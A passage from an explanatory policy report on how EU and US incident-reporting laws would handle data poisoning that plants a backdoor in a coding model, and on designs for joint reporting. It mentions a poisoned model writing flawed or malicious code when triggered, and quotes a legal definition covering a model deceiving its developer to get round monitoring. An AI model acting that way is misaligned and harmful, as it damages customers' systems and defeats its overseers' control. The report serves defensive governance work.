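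| An outsider planted the examples without breaking into anything | By day 117 | Uncertain | By day 113, as an exploited vulnerability |
| The company finds the backdoor on day 30, before release | Probably no report | By day 31, but only if the incident is significant | Probably no report |

#### No harm yet

If the company finds the backdoor before anyone exploits it, the case probably isn't a serious incident under the AI Act, because the Act's definition requires harm. It might still count as a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the code, since the insider's tampering breached the company's security. But the code covers breaches that result from the model's involvement, and this breach is what created the backdoor. So the company probably doesn't have to tell the AI Office, although it would be sensible to do so.

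The security duties are wider because potential damage can be enough to trigger them. The insider compromised the integrity of stored data, and a backdoor that makes the model write flawed code for thousands of customers could cause considerable damage. It could also put malicious code on their systems, which the Cyber Resilience Act treats as severe.

These reports depend on the assumption that both security laws cover the company. If the company is outside NIS2 and offers its model only through a website, neither law is likely to apply. Nobody would then have to tell any of these authorities about a backdoor in a model that the public already uses.

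#### An outsider who broke into nothing

Suppose the poisoned examples come from public web pages that an outsider wrote and the company collected. The report to the AI Office is still due by day 117, because it depends on the harm. The Cyber Resilience Act also applies as before, because a malicious actor exploited a flaw in the product, however the flaw got there.

NIS2 is less clear. Its definition does not depend on whether the outsider had permission to publish the pages, which removes one of the difficulties in the American definition. The company could still argue, as under American law, that it chose to collect them, but the stronger argument is that the hidden examples compromised the integrity of its data. A cautious company would send the early warning within 24 hours and settle the legal question afterwards.

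#### Discovery before release

Finding the backdoor on day 30 removes most of the reporting duties. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the AI Act does not cover models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply either, because the product is not yet on sale.

However, a model can count as being on the market before its public release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some models that a company uses in internal processes essential to a product or service for others. Under the Commission's 2024 answers, the usual exception for purely internal use also does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 55 might therefore apply if the company's programmers were already using the model on day 30 to write software for customers. Even then, the company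 would have to report only if the model had caused serious harm.

NIS2 could still require a report because it counts the organisation's own financial loss. A company that has to scrap a training run costing millions might have a significant incident even though no customer was in danger. The dual-classification rule, by contrast, does not count clean-up costs as an AI harm. If the company can remove the examples cheaply before training, or if NIS2 does not cover the company, nobody has to report the case under these laws. Other developers who use the same contractor or dataset may then never hear about it.

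### The United States

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), compares the California and New York laws. Both use the term "critical safety incident", and New York has adopted California's definition.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | California Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
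| New York's RAISE Act | The same kind of incident | New York State, which is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Not in force, because the final rule is still awaiting White House review |

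A critical safety incident can take four forms:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's parameters without authority, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

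The hospital breach would probably not qualify in California. The attacker stole data, but nobody died or was injured, and the loss was far below the scale of a catastrophe. The state's data-breach laws could still require the hospital group to notify patients.

If a patient died because the breach shut down a hospital system, the first form might apply. The insider changed the model's parameters only through the company's own training run, but had no authority to corrupt it, so the change was arguably unauthorised. That argument is weaker for an outsider who only published web pages. If the argument failed, California would get no report, even though someone had died.

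CIRCIA would concern the hospital group more than the AI company, since it covers operators of critical infrastructure. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported in July that CISA expected to finish the rule by September, but the rule was still pending in November. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA has meanwhile added details from MITRE's ATT&CK to its incident reporting form. ATT&CK catalogues conventional attacks, so it suits the break-in at the hospital group better than the poisoning that made it possible.

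## Where would split reporting fail, and can it be repaired?

Split reporting means a company reports one event to two authorities and gives each the part relevant to its work. It is weakest when nobody connects the two reports. A single form sent to both authorities under one case number would fix much of this. It would not stop a company from misdescribing what happened, or settle how much the public should learn about a backdoor.

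The best evidence comes from ordinary cyberattacks, because American companies have had to report them to several agencies for years.

### What happened with overlapping cyber reports

When Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, it also told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to look for duplicated reporting duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) that DHS led a council of more than 30 departments and agencies, which delivered its report in September 2023, eight months late.

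*DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says the council counted 52 federal reporting requirements, of which 45 were in force and the rest were proposed. They involved 22 agencies. Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, and some rules only required reporting "promptly". Some communications companies had to report the same incident twice to the same regulator.

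The DHS report defined duplication as making one organisation report the same incident to more than one federal agency. Split reporting is duplication by that definition, even if each authority needs different facts.

DHS blamed differences in definitions, deadlines, report contents and submission methods. It recommended a common definition, a common form, a standard 72-hour deadline, follow-up reports and more sharing between agencies. The common definition would not have helped much with poisoning. It covers a substantial loss of a network's confidentiality, integrity or availability, disruption of a business, exposure of many people's personal information, and possible disruption of other critical infrastructure. A corrupted dataset on a network that works normally might meet none of these conditions.

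Progress since then has been slow. CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, Mascellino reports. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

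GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) found 48 regulations from 27 agencies that require companies to report cyber incidents, and described progress on harmonising the rules as limited. GAO and DHS counted differently, so comparing their totals does not prove that the burden grew, but it gives no sign that the burden shrank.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more direct remedy: a single entry point, run by ENISA, through which a company could meet its reporting duties under several laws. These included NIS2, the financial sector's cyber rules and data protection law, but not the AI Act. The company in the earlier example could therefore combine some of its security reports but would still report separately to the AI Office. The Commission put the entry point in a different bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, so the adoption of that law did not create it. Companies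 can use the entry point only once the European Parliament and the Council have adopted the bill and ENISA has built the system.

### When nobody knows the cause

As in the coding-model example, a company may have to send its first report before it knows whether anyone poisoned its model.

The usual answer is to ask for a short report first and details later. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, suggest this for severe AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a form that works this way. The company marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the authority gives the initial report an ID that the company quotes in later reports. The company also states whether dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage are known, estimated or unknown.

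One of the paper's open problems is how much the first report should say about causes. Under the European Commission's template, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definite cause. The OECD's framework calls for more detailed causes from the start. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions without enough guidance can produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. Their own form has one box for what the system did, without explanations, and another for suspected causes.

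The form still fits poisoning badly in two places. Its list of suspected causes includes "data issue", "external factors" and "unknown", but no option for deliberate tampering. It also defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, but a backdoored model functions normally whenever the trigger is absent.

Follow-up reports go to the authority that received the first one. If a company reports a harm to an AI authority and discovers the poisoning six months later, the security authority may not find out unless a separate reporting duty applies or someone forwards the report. The best repair is to send the first report to both authorities whenever the company answers "not known" to the question "was this an attack?"

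That would produce more reports that turn out to be irrelevant. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) reports that several participants raised a similar worry about CIRCIA, warning that the proposed standard could flood CISA with low-value information. Sending a case on only if it is already serious enough to report to one authority would keep the number down.

### Secrecy and public warning

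Security authorities tend to keep reports confidential, while people who collect AI incident reports want to publish them. CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure, and DHS asked Congress to exempt cyber incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. DHS also proposed letting law enforcement delay public notices that would create a significant risk.

The conflict is less severe between regulators, since the EU's AI authorities must also keep serious incident reports confidential. It is harder to decide what information from those reports should be made public.

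Wei and Heim's study examines who should receive reports. They chose nine American industries with established reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven features, including their purpose, who sends and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens after a report is made.

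Regulators usually receive compulsory reports, which help hold companies responsible. Bodies with no power to punish usually run voluntary schemes for learning from mistakes. Few systems serve both purposes well, because people are reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that might fine them.

Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting scheme. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, removes details that identify the person reporting, and has received more than two million reports since 1975. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The railways copied the scheme, but only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be as willing as airlines, partly because AI developers are reluctant to share information about their training data. A useful report of poisoning would have to include that information.

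Wei and Heim explicitly exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, although cybersecurity is one of the nine industries they study. They recognise that security and safety incidents can happen together, and suggest either separate systems or one system that routes each type, without choosing between them. Their study is therefore better evidence about who should receive reports of harm than about how to handle an attack that causes harm. All nine cases are American, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits.

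For poisoning, their findings support a third recipient for reports, one that cannot punish anyone and can warn other developers about a bad dataset. MITRE's confidential sharing scheme already does something similar. The public could learn which product caused harm, and when, while the trigger stayed secret until the developer had withdrawn or repaired the model. Some backdoors cannot be reliably repaired, so an authority would need a date for reviewing the secrecy, which could otherwise last indefinitely.

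### Two authorities with different facts

Several incomplete reports can be better than one. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources.

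That worked because somebody put the reports together. American electricity companies report incidents to two bodies with different thresholds, and the two receive different reports. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with energy companies, compares reports made under the grid's cybersecurity standards with those sent to the Department of Energy. Companies filed 16 reports under the standards in four years, none of which met the standards' own definition of a reportable incident. The gap between what the two bodies received was part of the record behind a federal order on reporting.

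In a poisoning case, a security authority might hear about an insider who altered a dataset, while an AI authority hears about a model that wrote faulty code. Even if both reports were accurate, neither authority would understand the whole case. A duty to share reports, like the one DHS recommended for cyber incidents, would help. If the reports conflict, the authorities should keep both versions, with their dates and sources, until investigators determine which is correct.

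The developer should not be the only source of incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. A customer may notice an agent behaving strangely long before the developer does, so any shared system needs a way to link the customer's report to the developer's.

### One attack, many records

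Public databases already have to merge reports of the same incident. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Counting reports instead of incidents would have given a total more than four times as high. Editors can merge news stories because the stories usually name the company and describe the same event. Staff who compare two confidential registers may have much less information for matching reports.

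Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether harm spread across many people or many deployments of one model is one incident or several, and poisoning also raises this question. Suppose an attacker poisons a public dataset, three developers train models on it, and those models cause losses at 20 companies. A security register might record three incidents and an AI register 20. The combined total of 23 would not match the number of attacks, poisoned models or victims.

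The registers should therefore link each harm to the poisoned model and each model to the attack. They could then publish separate totals for harms, poisoned models and attacks. A rule that allowed only one security record for each AI record would not work.

Even with an accurate total, we would know little about how dangerous poisoning is. Abraham and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents can rise because more people use AI or because journalists pay more attention. For self-driving cars in California, analysts can divide collisions by miles driven, but nobody has an equally good measure of how many models have been exposed to poisoned data.

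### Choosing the lighter duty

A company could describe poisoning as a data-quality problem and avoid a security report due within 24 hours. Another might call it a cyberattack, which makes the company look like a victim and may keep the details confidential.

There is good evidence from other industries that companies exploit unclear rules. According to Wei and Heim, the road safety regulator's requirements were vague about which documents on defects American carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers responded by denying that defects existed, giving confusing answers and claiming that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified.

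A study of state data-breach laws bears more directly on the choice between two labels. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The study also found that compulsory reporting to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. None of these cases involved AI, but a poorly drafted boundary between attacks and data errors would give companies a similar way to avoid reporting.

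The authorities should ask companies for facts and classify the incidents themselves. The dual-classification rule helps because a company that admits to either an attack or harm still has to answer questions about the other. A dishonest company can still omit important facts, so authorities need penalties for false reports and other sources, such as customers and researchers, to check reports against.

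### Reports or repairs

Industry representatives told GAO that reporting the same incident to several agencies leaves less time to respond to it. According to Ampyx Cyber, financial companies at a later GAO panel in July 2026 gave the example of one incident with three deadlines. The credit union regulator wanted a report within 72 hours and the securities regulator within four business days, while CIRCIA would add a third report within 24 to 72 hours. Each body had its own definition of what to report.

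The complaint is plausible, particularly for poisoning, because the few engineers who can trace bad training data may have to help with every report while also trying to withdraw the model. However, these companies would benefit from lighter rules, the July panel had only six members, and the published accounts give no figures for the hours lost.

Short first reports would reduce the problem, as would agreements that let one report satisfy two agencies. CISA's draft rule would allow such agreements, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Abolishing one of the reports would save more time, but a prompt warning can help limit the damage when other developers are about to train on the same dataset.

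### Four designs

| Failure | Two separate reports | One form with two labels and automatic routing | A lead authority that refers cases | A shared identifier for separate records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause unknown at first | Remains | Reduced, if "not known" sends the form to both | Reduced, if the lead refers unclear cases | Reduced once someone finds the cause |
| Secrecy conflicts with public warning | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
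| Partial or conflicting facts | Remains | Reduced for reports from one company | Reduced for cases it refers | Reduced once someone links the records |
| Double counting | Remains | Mostly repaired | Mostly repaired for cases it refers | Mostly repaired |
| Company chooses the lighter duty | Remains | Reduced | Reduced | Remains |
| Reporting delays containment | Remains | Mostly repaired | Reduced | Remains |

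Reporting separately lets each authority apply its own secrecy rules, and a leak from one does not expose everything the other knows. But the company does the same work twice, and nothing brings the two accounts together.

One form with automatic routing saves the most time. Wei and Heim describe a similar system at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which passes reports of environmental damage to one agency and railway accidents to another. Electricity companies can also use the energy department's form to report under the grid's cybersecurity standards. People who report an oil spill usually know what it is, but the cause of a suspected poisoning can be unclear. Routing by type would fail in those unclear cases unless the reports went to both authorities. A central store of unrepaired backdoors and their triggers would also attract attackers, so each authority should see only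 the fields it needs.

A lead authority gives the company one contact and can resolve conflicting accounts, but it may send other agencies only the cases it considers important. An AI regulator that waits for harm would have little reason to refer a dormant backdoor, and a cybersecurity agency might close a case once the intruder had lost access, even if the poisoned model was still hurting people. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid seeking reports that could make them look bad. A legal duty to refer cases by a fixed deadline would limit this discretion.

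The shared identifier is probably the easiest change. Sidhu and colleagues propose an ID only to connect successive reports to one body, but two authorities could use the same number. They could then keep separate files and still connect late findings to the original case. This would not save the company any work. If a hospital and an AI developer reported the same incident independently, their reports would also start with different numbers, which staff would need to be able to link later. Staff should also keep the number out of public records, because it could reveal that a confidential security report exists.

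The best design is one form that also issues a shared identifier, though it depends on companies answering honestly, and separate publication rules would have to address the secrecy problem. The form should also ask whether anyone deliberately altered the training data or the model, which current forms do not, and accept "not known" as an answer. CISA's revised form, which Mascellino describes, asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, but poisoning by an outsider who plants text on a public website may involve none of these.
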